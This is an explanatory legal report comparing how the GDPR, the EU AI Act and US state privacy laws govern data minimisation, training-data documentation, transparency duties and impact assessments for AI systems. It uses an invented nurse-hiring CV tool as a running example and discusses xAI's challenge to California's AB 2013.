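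Fourteen of the 19 general privacy laws that states passed between 2018 and 2024 contain the common minimisation rule, including those of Colorado, Virginia and Texas. Utah, Iowa and Rhode Island had no explicit minimisation duty when Francis compared the laws. Many state laws also exempt certain internal uses. Virginia's law, for example, lets companies use data for internal research to develop, improve or repair products, and much model training fits that description. Such exemptions can carry their own minimisation duty. In Connecticut, the exempt use must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the exempt purpose.

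### California: what would people expect?

California's rule covers collecting, using, keeping and sharing personal information. Section 7002 of the regulations adds that the purpose must match what a reasonable consumer would expect. That expectation depends on the consumer's relationship with the business; the kind, amount and source of the data; how it is collected or processed; how specific, prominent and clear the disclosures are; and how obvious it is that other companies, such as service providers, are involved.

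A clear notice helps the business but is not decisive, which is why Francis calls the rule a hybrid. The state's privacy agency gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users are unlikely to expect it to collect information unrelated to the flashlight. A business that wants to go beyond what users expect needs either consent or a disclosed purpose compatible with the original context.

A separate test governs the amount of data. The business has to consider the minimum information needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers and its safeguards against that harm. A company that removes names and addresses from CVs before training can therefore justify a larger dataset than one that trains on the raw files.

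California also regulates retention directly. A business must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide, and may not keep it for longer than the disclosed purpose reasonably requires. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* notes that, since January 2025, the statutory definition of personal information has included AI systems that can output such information. A business that deletes CVs but keeps a model able to reproduce them may therefore still be keeping the information.

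### Maryland: what did the person ask for?

Under the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, whether data collection is necessary depends on what the customer requested. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* points out that businesses cannot make unnecessary collection lawful by updating their disclosures.

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to Martins in *Maryland's New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues*. A 2025 bill in the Maryland General Assembly, *House Bill 1365*, would have replaced the law's wording about a requested product with the wording common in other states' laws, but it did not pass.

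Maryland's rule for ordinary personal data limits only collection, so it is less of an obstacle to AI training than it sounds. Francis explains that a company can process validly collected data for any purpose it has adequately disclosed. For example, a language school that marks adult students' essays online needs to collect those essays, and if its notice mentions training, it can probably train a model on them too. It could not demand extra essays just for training. If an essay reveals the student's religion, the stricter rule for sensitive data also covers later use of the essay, and training a model is hardly "strictly necessary" for marking it.

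It is still unclear how strictly Maryland will apply the word "necessary". According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a business can go by what a reasonable consumer expects to happen to the data. That is close to California's test. In *Data Minimization*, a presentation to Vermont's legislature, Francis (2026) asks whether the two standards are converging.

Companies may also try to avoid the rule. A careers website could define its product as "CV advice that learns from every user", so that training becomes part of what people request. Or it could show a pop-up and argue that everyone who clicked "agree" requested the training. The statute offers some support for relying on consent, because it allows processing for an incompatible purpose with consent and defines processing to include collection. But the specific limit on collection could also be read as overriding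 this general rule.

In May 2025 guidance on a similar law that protects teenagers' data, New York's attorney general said that a company cannot escape the limit simply by marketing its core service as one that includes tracking for personalised advertising. Maryland does not have to follow this reasoning, but if it did, the careers website could not rely on its own definition of its product.

In Maryland, a company that scrapes the web has to rely on the exemption for public information, because the people in its data never requested anything from it. Companies there can still train on public, de-identified or synthetic data, and on much of what they collect to provide a service, so it would overstate Maryland's rule to call it a "hidden AI ban", as two critics called a similar federal proposal.

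### Has any other state followed Maryland?

No other state had put Maryland's test into a general privacy law by mid-October 2026. Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon considered it in 2025 but decided against it, according to Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*.

Connecticut changed its rule, and since 1 July 2026 companies there have had to limit collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate". Maryland's law uses the same words, but Connecticut still measures necessity against the purposes the company disclosed, and Kim doubts that the new wording changes much in practice. For sensitive data, companies now need both consent and a "reasonably necessary" basis (Foley & Lardner, *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act*).

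Connecticut's change to the rule on new purposes matters more for training on data that has already been collected. A company needs consent for a "material new purpose", and the statute now lists factors for recognising one. These include what people expected when they handed over the data, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the possible effects on those people, and the safeguards. The list resembles the GDPR's test for compatible purposes.

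Vermont's June 2026 law has the same collection limit and consent rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Vermont Data Privacy Bill Signed into Law* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the year's four new laws, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, as largely modelled on Virginia's.

Massachusetts could become the second state with Maryland's standard. Its Senate passed a bill with the same two tests, "reasonably necessary" for ordinary data and "strictly necessary" for sensitive data. The House version would let companies collect sensitive data with consent, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *Lawmakers look to reconcile competing consumer data privacy proposals*. Negotiators from both chambers began to reconcile the bills in the summer of 2026. In October, *To maximize consumer protection* (Suresh, 2026) still described the law as a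 future one.

The Massachusetts House bill exempts what a company does to "provide, maintain, improve or update" a product that the consumer requested, and the word "improve" could decide whether the state's law restricts AI training at all. The advocacy groups EPIC and Consumer Reports warn in their *Letter to MA Data Privacy Conferees* (2026) that "improve" could cover anything from training AI systems to selling location data. They claim that no state has such a broad exemption, but Virginia's exemption for internal research also covers improving products, so the idea is less unusual than they suggest. The exemption would do more damage in Massachusetts than in Virginia because it would weaken a much stricter rule.

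### Does the AI Act demand more data than the GDPR allows?

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. They cover training data, the validation data that developers use to tune a model, and the test data they hold back for a final check. All three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The data must also suit the people and setting the system is meant for. For example, applications to university hospitals in Bavaria would be poor training data for a system that ranks applicants to care homes in Hamburg.

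The provider has to assess how much data it needs and check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. For hiring tools, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

The AI Act's requirements for "representative" and "complete" data legally conflict little with data minimisation, though companies may read them as reasons to collect more. Under both Article 10 and the GDPR, the data needed depends on the purpose, and the GDPR requires data to be "adequate", so a company can also have too little. Recital 69 of the AI Act confirms that data minimisation applies to AI systems that process personal data. Under recital 67, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not prevent developers from using privacy-preserving techniques.

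The two duties often favour removing the same data. Duplicates, outdated entries and fields irrelevant to the job make a dataset worse under Article 10 and larger than necessary under the GDPR. A photo on a CV, for example, adds nothing legitimate to a ranking of nurses and lets the model learn from their age or skin colour.

Keeping less data can make it harder to check whether a tool treats small groups fairly. Suppose 1% of the invented company's 2 million past applications, or 20,000, come from nurses who trained outside the EU. If the company randomly cuts the set to 100,000 applications, only about 1,000 from these nurses remain. That may be too few to check whether the tool ranks them fairly, especially once the company divides them by country. A better approach would be to keep all 20,000 and draw the other 80,000 from everyone else. The total is the same, and the tool will probably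 work better for the people it is most likely to misjudge. But those people lose more privacy, since the company uses all of their applications and only about 4% of the others.

Neither law specifies when a training set is large enough. A company can call another million CVs useful if they would make its ranking a tenth of a percentage point more accurate, but it is debatable whether they are necessary. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB expects companies to assess the planned volume of personal data against less intrusive alternatives. The GDPR requires the controller to prove that it complies, so a company that has never measured what the extra data contribute would struggle to show that it needs them.

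Article 10 does not bind general-purpose AI models as such. The Act's chapter on these models does not require training data to be representative or free of errors, so in the EU the GDPR is the main limit on the quantity of personal data. The company with the CV tool must meet Article 10 for the applications and profiles it uses to adapt the language model. Its responsibility for the web text that the other firm used to train the model is less clear, and it has probably never seen that text. It can at least test the finished tool on representative applications, which the Act requires anyway.

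### What counts as minimisation in practice

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that training can require large datasets. In the guidance on AI that it began publishing in 2024, it expects developers to select and clean their data to avoid unnecessary personal data. It also recommends a pilot study, in which a developer tests a design on a small or artificial dataset before collecting the full one.

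When selecting data from CVs, the company has to decide which fields the model needs. It probably needs qualifications, experience and dates of employment, but not home addresses, photos or marital status. The company then has to find personal details in free text. Software can recognise telephone numbers by their pattern, but names are harder, since "Florence" may be an applicant's name or the city where she trained. Such filters reduce the amount of personal data but do not remove all of it.

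Opinion 28/2024 mentions two related measures. A company can pseudonymise the data, or it can mask names and email addresses or replace them with invented ones. The EDPB considers the second particularly suitable when the actual content of those details doesn't matter, as in training language models. For example, a model can learn from a nurse's CV how to describe ten years of intensive care work without being given the nurse's name. The rest of the CV may still identify the nurse, so the GDPR usually continues to apply.

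A company can also train its tool on synthetic data, in this case artificial CVs generated by a program that has learned the patterns in real ones. Fewer people and systems then handle the real CVs, but the company still needs a lawful dataset of them to build the generator. If that dataset includes only one male midwife from a small town, the generator may reproduce his details.

Deduplication removes repeated text. If a nurse sent the same CV to twelve hospitals, the training set needs only one copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on datasets with such repetitions copied over 1% of their unprompted output verbatim from the training data. Models trained on the deduplicated sets produced memorised text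 about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

The experiment shows that a company can remove duplicate text from its training data without reducing performance. It does not show the same for CVs from different people, because a second person's CV adds new information, while a second copy of a text adds almost none.

*Differential privacy* protects against memorisation more strongly. The developer limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. Adding or removing one record then changes the probability of any particular result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained this way with an ε of 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. Google found it about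 as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which is a large loss of capability for a commercial product. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about people but doesn't reduce the data the company collects, so it cannot replace selection and deletion.

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The CNIL says that after the development phase, once developers no longer need the training data for their daily work, they should in principle delete the data. It allows them to keep some for maintenance or improvement if they can justify it, store the data separately and restrict access. A company can therefore keep a test set to check whether a new version of its tool is fairer than the previous one, but it can't keep data just because they might be useful one day.

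### Ten years of rejected applications

Suppose the invented company wants to train the next version of its model on every application its clients have rejected in the past ten years. Rejected applications are relevant, because a model trained only on successful ones cannot learn how the two differ, but the ten-year period is harder to justify.

Maryland's strict law does not cover these applicants, because the Maryland Attorney General confirms that it does not protect people acting in an employment context. If it did apply, the nurse's application for a vacancy would count as the request. An employer could collect the data it needed to assess her for that post. It could also reuse ordinary data for training if it had disclosed this and the purpose was compatible, but it would have to leave out anything that revealed her health or religion.

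The common state rule would be easier to satisfy, but Colorado's law excludes applicants, and according to Morgan Lewis, so do the four new laws of 2026. If these laws covered applicants, the company could probably keep applications that arrived under a notice mentioning AI training, since the common wording sets no separate storage limit. Few notices from 2016 are likely to have mentioned it. Where the notice didn't, training would be a new purpose, and the company would need either consent or a good argument that this purpose was compatible with the original one.

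California's privacy law covers job applicants, and keeping ten years of applications for training would be difficult to defend there. A nurse who applied to a hospital in 2017 dealt with the hospital and may never have heard of the software company. A decade of full CVs is a large amount of information, and she would hardly have expected hers to train a product for other employers. State employment law requires employers to keep applications for at least four years, but that rule preserves evidence for discrimination claims and does not make the files available for training. The employer could make a reasonable case for using recent applications to improve its own ranking of applicants, if it removed names and gave clear notice. It would need consent to use older ones.

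Under the GDPR, the company should first check whether it may still hold the applications. In Germany, rejected applicants have two months to claim compensation for discrimination and another three to sue, so employers commonly delete their files after about six months. If the company held the applications only as a processor, it had to delete or return them, whichever the hospital chose, when its service ended. A ten-year archive may therefore be evidence of an earlier breach of the GDPR.

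The company can test how many years of lawfully held applications it needs by training versions of the tool on the latest one, two, four and ten years, then comparing them on recent applications left out of training. Suppose the versions match experienced recruiters' judgments in 81%, 84%, 85% and 85% of cases, respectively. The six oldest years then add nothing measurable, so the company cannot call them necessary. They may even do harm, because the model could learn any prejudice in hospitals' decisions about whom to reject a decade ago.

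If the ten-year version were clearly better for a small group, such as nurses who trained abroad, the company could make a case for keeping that group's older applications and deleting the rest. Otherwise, it can defend keeping about four years of applications, provided that it removes names, photos and other unnecessary fields and sets a deletion date. It should repeat the test before each new version, since the next model may need less than four years of data.

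## What must developers document about training data, and who may see it?

A company that tests how many years of applications it needs should record the result as evidence of GDPR compliance. Several other laws require documents about training data, which differ mainly in who may read them. In the EU, authorities can get the fullest descriptions, but only on request. Business customers get a shorter version, the public gets a summary, and the people whom the data describes get a notice they may never see. In the US, apart from the assessments covered in the next section, the main documents are a summary that California requires developers of generative AI to publish and a description that Colorado requires developers to give their business customers.

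### Files for the regulator

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include datasheets on the training data where relevant. These datasheets describe the datasets in general terms, give their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Timnit Gebru and other AI researchers proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where every component has one.

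Article 10 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the provider to keep track of where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. For the invented company's 2 million past applications, an accurate entry would be "CVs that nurses sent to hospitals to apply for advertised posts". That entry would show the change of purpose that makes using the applications hard to justify under the GDPR. The company's AI Act records could therefore become evidence against it under the GDPR.

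Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read this file before the first sale. The provider keeps the file until a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, requests it. That authority can also inspect the training data if its task requires it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation. All these bodies must keep trade secrets confidential. Small firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form. The invented company must have the full file ready by 2 December 2027.

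The firm behind the language model already has a similar duty. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, it must be able to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, a description of its training, test and validation data. The description covers:

- the type and provenance of the data, and how the firm obtained and selected them
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics
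- cleaning and filtering
- measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases

Open-source models are exempt from this file unless they pose a systemic risk.

The GDPR's record of processing under Article 30 is much less detailed. It includes the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deletion dates and security measures. A data protection authority can ask to see it. The record doesn't have to include where the data came from or how many people it covers, so a single entry could cover all 2 million applications.

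The company also needs its written reasoning on legitimate interest, including any test of how much data the model requires, because the record alone would not prove that the training was lawful. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a company that calls its trained model anonymous must also be able to document its anonymity.

A company can save work by keeping one good datasheet for each dataset. The appliedAI Institute's *Data documentation* maps such datasheets to Articles 10, 11 and 13 of the AI Act. With a few added fields, such as the legal basis and the deletion date, the same datasheet could supply most of the information for the company's GDPR record.

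### What a business customer receives

A company that builds on another firm's language model gets less information about the training data than the AI Office does. Annex XII entitles the company to know the data's type, provenance and curation methods, but not the number of data points, how the firm selected them or how it checked for bias. The company with the CV tool may therefore learn that the model's maker used filtered web pages and licensed books, but not whether those pages included a forum where recruiters mocked foreign applicants.

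The German employer, as the deployer of the finished tool, will receive instructions for use under Article 13. These must include relevant information about the training, validation and test data "when appropriate", given the purpose of the system. The information seems clearly appropriate in this case, because an employer can hardly judge a ranking of care workers without knowing that the tool was trained on applications to university hospitals. However, a provider could read "when appropriate" as permission to write very little.

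Colorado's duty to inform deployers is firmer. From 1 January 2027, *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to give each deployer a description of the categories of data, including personal data, used to train the tool. The developer must also describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its output. This duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the tool to influence important decisions, as the invented company did.

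The duty covers categories only, so listing "CVs, cover letters and public professional profiles" would probably be enough. The developer doesn't have to state how many CVs it used, how old they are or which employers supplied them. It can also present the information in a way that protects its trade secrets. If it withholds something the deployer needs for its own notices to applicants, it must say so.

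The developer has to describe the categories of training data only "to the extent known". The invented company knows its own 2 million applications but not the web text behind the language model. Colorado treats a component's maker as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for such tools, and not if someone else integrated it without the maker's knowledge. The maker of a general language model will therefore often have no duty to explain its data. The Colorado employer may then depend on what the invented company received under Annex XII in the EU, if the company's contract allows it to share that information.

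The company must also tell its customers about material updates, including new versions likely to change the tool's outputs in a way relevant to its use. Public release notes are enough if the company alerts each deployer directly. Developers must keep their records for at least three years after creating them, and deployers must keep theirs for at least three years after the decision. A company that sells the same tool in Germany will have to keep its technical file for ten years.

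### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline".

The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are below 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The last part covers measures to respect copyright reservations and remove illegal content. The part in between, on sources, is the most useful. According to Mondaq and the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it includes these fields:

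| Source | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Existing datasets | Large ones individually; smaller ones can share a description |
| Licensed content | Whether the provider obtained content under licences from rights holders |
| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers, period of collection, description of the content, list of main domains |
| Users | Whether the provider used interactions with the model or data from its other services, such as email |
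| Synthetic data | Whether other AI models generated training data |

The rule on domains is the most specific. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the requirement that the provider list "the top 10% of all domain names", which the template ranks by how much content was scraped from them. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A large provider that scrapes 2 million domains has to name 200,000 of them, while a small firm that scrapes the same domains has to name only 1,000. Both lists would almost certainly include a large professional network, but they would probably omit the website of a nurses' choir in Dresden. Even for a listed domain, the summary doesn't show which pages the provider copied.

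The Commission's FAQ stresses that the summary helps rights holders check whether a provider respected the conditions for text and data mining. The summary is less useful to someone concerned about privacy, because the template has no compulsory field for the categories of personal data in the training set or the number of people affected. The field on user data is the most helpful to individuals, since it shows customers whether the provider trains on chats or emails.

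The company with the CV tool probably doesn't have to publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that adapts a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, and so has to publish a summary, only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training an existing model on 2.5 million CVs and profiles would fall far short of that. The public will therefore have a summary of the data used to train the original language model, but not of the applications and profiles used to train the tool to rank nurses.

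### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation on their training data since 1 January 2026. The statutory list, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out, has twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
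3. the number of data points, in ranges or estimates if necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
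10. when the collection took place, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used or still uses synthetic data

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California's law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no size threshold. A developer must publish the documentation before releasing a system or a substantial update, which can include retraining or fine-tuning. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies.

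AB 2013 covers generative systems that are not general-purpose models, which the EU template does not. But it applies only to systems publicly available to Californians. The invented company's tool may fall outside the law both because the company sells only to employers and because a score isn't the kind of content that generative AI produces. If the company added a free assistant that writes cover letters for applicants, it would have to publish a summary of that assistant's training data.

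The seventh topic in AB 2013, which matters most for privacy, is whether the training data includes personal information, and developers need only answer yes or no. The law uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes much of what people have made public. A developer that trained on millions of public profiles might so answer "no", or answer "yes" only because it also trained on its users' chats. In the EU summary, the developer would at least have to name the network that most of the profiles came from.

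### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), it published a short summary the next day that it described as revealing no trade secrets, but argued that the law would force it to disclose more. The company has since become SpaceXAI, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports, though the courts still use its old name.

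xAI's main claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Goodwin (2026) explains that xAI treats its training data as trade secrets, which would lose their value once competitors could read about them. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes two versions of the claim. In one, California appropriates the secrets outright; in the other, it regulates them so heavily that the effect is the same. As evidence of secrecy, xAI pointed to its access controls and staff confidentiality rules, and to court orders that protected training data in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity (PPC Land).

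xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and the summary has to include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. A developer that covers all twelve therefore can't be certain that it has complied.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He agreed that xAI had standing to sue, because the company had published only a limited summary and the state had not ruled out enforcement. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

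The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI argued that differences between datasets matter to competition, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Judge Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. xAI may be able to fix its claim by giving the court specific evidence, under seal if necessary.

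The speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. American courts use three tests that matter here:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must have a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, which courts apply to many rules on commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
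- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. The state may require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Judge Bernal found that California's AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products. He saw no sign that the state wanted to influence the models' output. Although he was tempted by the lenient *Zauderer* test, he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he left open whether the law requires more than necessary, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim.

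The judge was less receptive to the vagueness claim. He reasoned that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of required topics can be clear enough without being complete. He left some questions for later, including whether "development" data are broader than "training" data.

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591), according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group that supports the law. The company's opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. xAI wants strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

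California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)) and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. California's supporters want the court to apply a more lenient test than Bernal did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that the law does not require developers to disclose datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's own brief, also favours a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products.

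The comparison with an ingredient label works well for the sources, size and age of a dataset. It works less well for the words "not limited to", because they leave developers unable to tell, as a food maker can, when their disclosure is complete. Popular AI reports that at the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The open-ended wording seems to be the most vulnerable part of the state's case, although the court could resolve the problem by reading the twelve topics as the limit of what the state may enforce.

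Earlier rulings by the Ninth Circuit support both sides. In 2024 it blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In 2025 it rejected drug makers' challenge to an Oregon law that requires them to report on price increases. Facts about training data are more like facts about prices than like opinions on hate speech, which favours California.

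The court may also block only part of the law. In November 2026, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The judges could similarly uphold the requirements to disclose the datasets' sources and dates, but block the requirement to describe how the datasets further the system's purpose, which calls for more explanation.

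The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November 2026. AB 2013 remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the legal test the judges choose could affect many other laws. A broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies would threaten the transparency rules in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer. If xAI won on trade secrets or vagueness instead, AB 2013 might be struck down, but the other laws would be at less risk.

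### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published training data summaries for California. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's covers its systems in a single account and lists four broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also lists broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material.

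Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report published before AB 2013 applied, lists nearly the same categories. It also states that Anthropic uses data from users who have opted in, and that its web crawler follows websites' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages. Website owners and users would find these details more useful than another general category, because they can learn from them how to keep their data out.

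Developers who are willing can provide much more specific information in the EU template. In 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, completed the template for its small language model SmolLM3. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did the same for their model Apertus. Both projects identify public datasets used to train their models, so a researcher can open one and search it for a web address, a sentence or a name, which would be impossible if the developer had written only "public material".

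The makers of these two models wanted to be open from the start, so the models are not representative. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 for transparency, gives a better sense of general practice. The average for 13 companies was 40 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed both the companies and the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data were among the subjects on which companies revealed least. The index doesn't measure compliance with AB 2013, which did not yet apply, but it shows that most developers weren't publishing much of this information voluntarily.

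### What the people in the data learn

The GDPR is the only law in this comparison that generally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from another source. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere. Both notices must state the company's identity, its purposes and legal basis, the recipients, the retention period and the person's rights. An Article 14 notice must also state the categories of data and their source, and the company has at most a month to provide it.

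The hospitals must inform applicants before using the 2 million past applications for a new purpose, such as passing them to the company for training. The company must also inform the applicants under Article 14 of the GDPR, because it received the applications from the hospitals. One message from each hospital can fulfil both duties if it contains everything the two notices require. The hospitals should send it before they remove the contact details, because the company may be unable to reach the applicants afterwards.

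Scrapers usually rely on the exception in Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR. A company need not inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them. The argument is convincing for billions of web pages, because many mention people without contact details, and identifying and tracing them all would require a developer to collect even more personal data.

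The argument that notifying people would take disproportionate effort is less convincing for 500,000 professional profiles. If 200,000 of them show an email address, emailing those people would cost almost nothing. In a comparable case in 2019, the Polish data protection authority fined a company about €220,000. The company had copied business owners' details from public registers and emailed roughly 90,000 of them, but only put a notice on its website for millions of others because letters would have been expensive. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed objected. A Warsaw court later set aside the amount of the fine but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business.

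The Polish case suggests that cost alone is a weak excuse for not contacting people when a company has their addresses. It also shows why a scraper might prefer to post a notice on its website rather than email people. More than one in eight of the people who received an email objected, whereas hardly anyone looks for the privacy notice of a company they have never heard of. The CNIL accepts a general notice where contacting people individually would be disproportionate, but such a notice helps only people who already suspect that the company has their data.

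Someone who suspects this can make an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company must confirm whether it processes their data and provide any available information on the source. If it has removed the names, it may be unable to find the right CV unless the person supplies more details, such as their employers and dates of employment.

Under US state privacy laws, a general notice is usually enough, and a company has no duty to trace people whose data it scraped. Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut has also required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This is the most direct statement on AI training that any of these laws requires, and customers can find it without reading a technical document.

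The Connecticut notice has several gaps. It covers only large language models, so a company doesn't have to disclose that it trains an image generator or a conventional scoring model. A company can give the same "yes" whether it used a few support chats or ten years of messages. The state's law also excludes public information and job applicants, so the invented company could train its tool on Connecticut nurses' applications and scraped profiles without mentioning them in the notice.

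Neither the EU nor any of these states requires a searchable index of training data where people could look up their name or website. A nurse who wants to know whether a model was trained on her CV has to guess which companies might have used the CV and ask each one.

| Document on training data | Law | Who may see it | Applying in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file with datasheets | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities, on request | No; from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
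| Instructions for use | AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | No; from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| General-purpose model file | AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, with more time for older models |
| Information for companies building on the model | AI Act, Annex XII | Those companies | Yes, with more time for older models |
| Public training summary | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone | Yes, with more time for older models |
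| Record of processing | GDPR, Article 30 | Data protection authority, on request | Yes |
| Notice to individuals | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The people in the data, or everyone if the exception applies | Yes |
| Twelve-topic documentation | California, AB 2013 | Everyone | Yes, during xAI's appeal |
| Categories of training data | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployers | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| Statement on training large language models | Connecticut's privacy law | Everyone | Yes |
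| Individual message about scraped data | GDPR only, unless the exception applies | The person concerned | Yes |
| Complete list of scraped domains | None | – | – |
| Searchable index of people in the training data | None | – | – |

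## Which impact assessments does one AI system trigger?

An impact assessment examines how training an AI system, or using the finished tool, could affect people. The organisation responsible usually has to write it before the training or use begins. EU and US laws require assessments from different companies at different times, so one CV tool can trigger half a dozen by its maker and its customers, although an employer in Colorado can use the same tool without writing any.

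| Assessment | Who must do it | Trigger | Who receives it | Can a bad result stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Controller | Processing likely to create a high risk for people | The authority, on request or if a high risk remains | Yes, if the authority objects |
| Risk management (AI Act, Article 9) | Provider | Any high-risk system | Authorities, on request | Yes; remaining risks must be acceptable |
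| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, firms providing public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | Not expressly |
| Risk assessment (California) | Business | One of six listed activities | The privacy agency or attorney general, on request | Unclear |
| Data protection assessment (Colorado) | Controller | Processing with a heightened risk of harm | Attorney general, on request | Yes |

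### The GDPR's broad trigger

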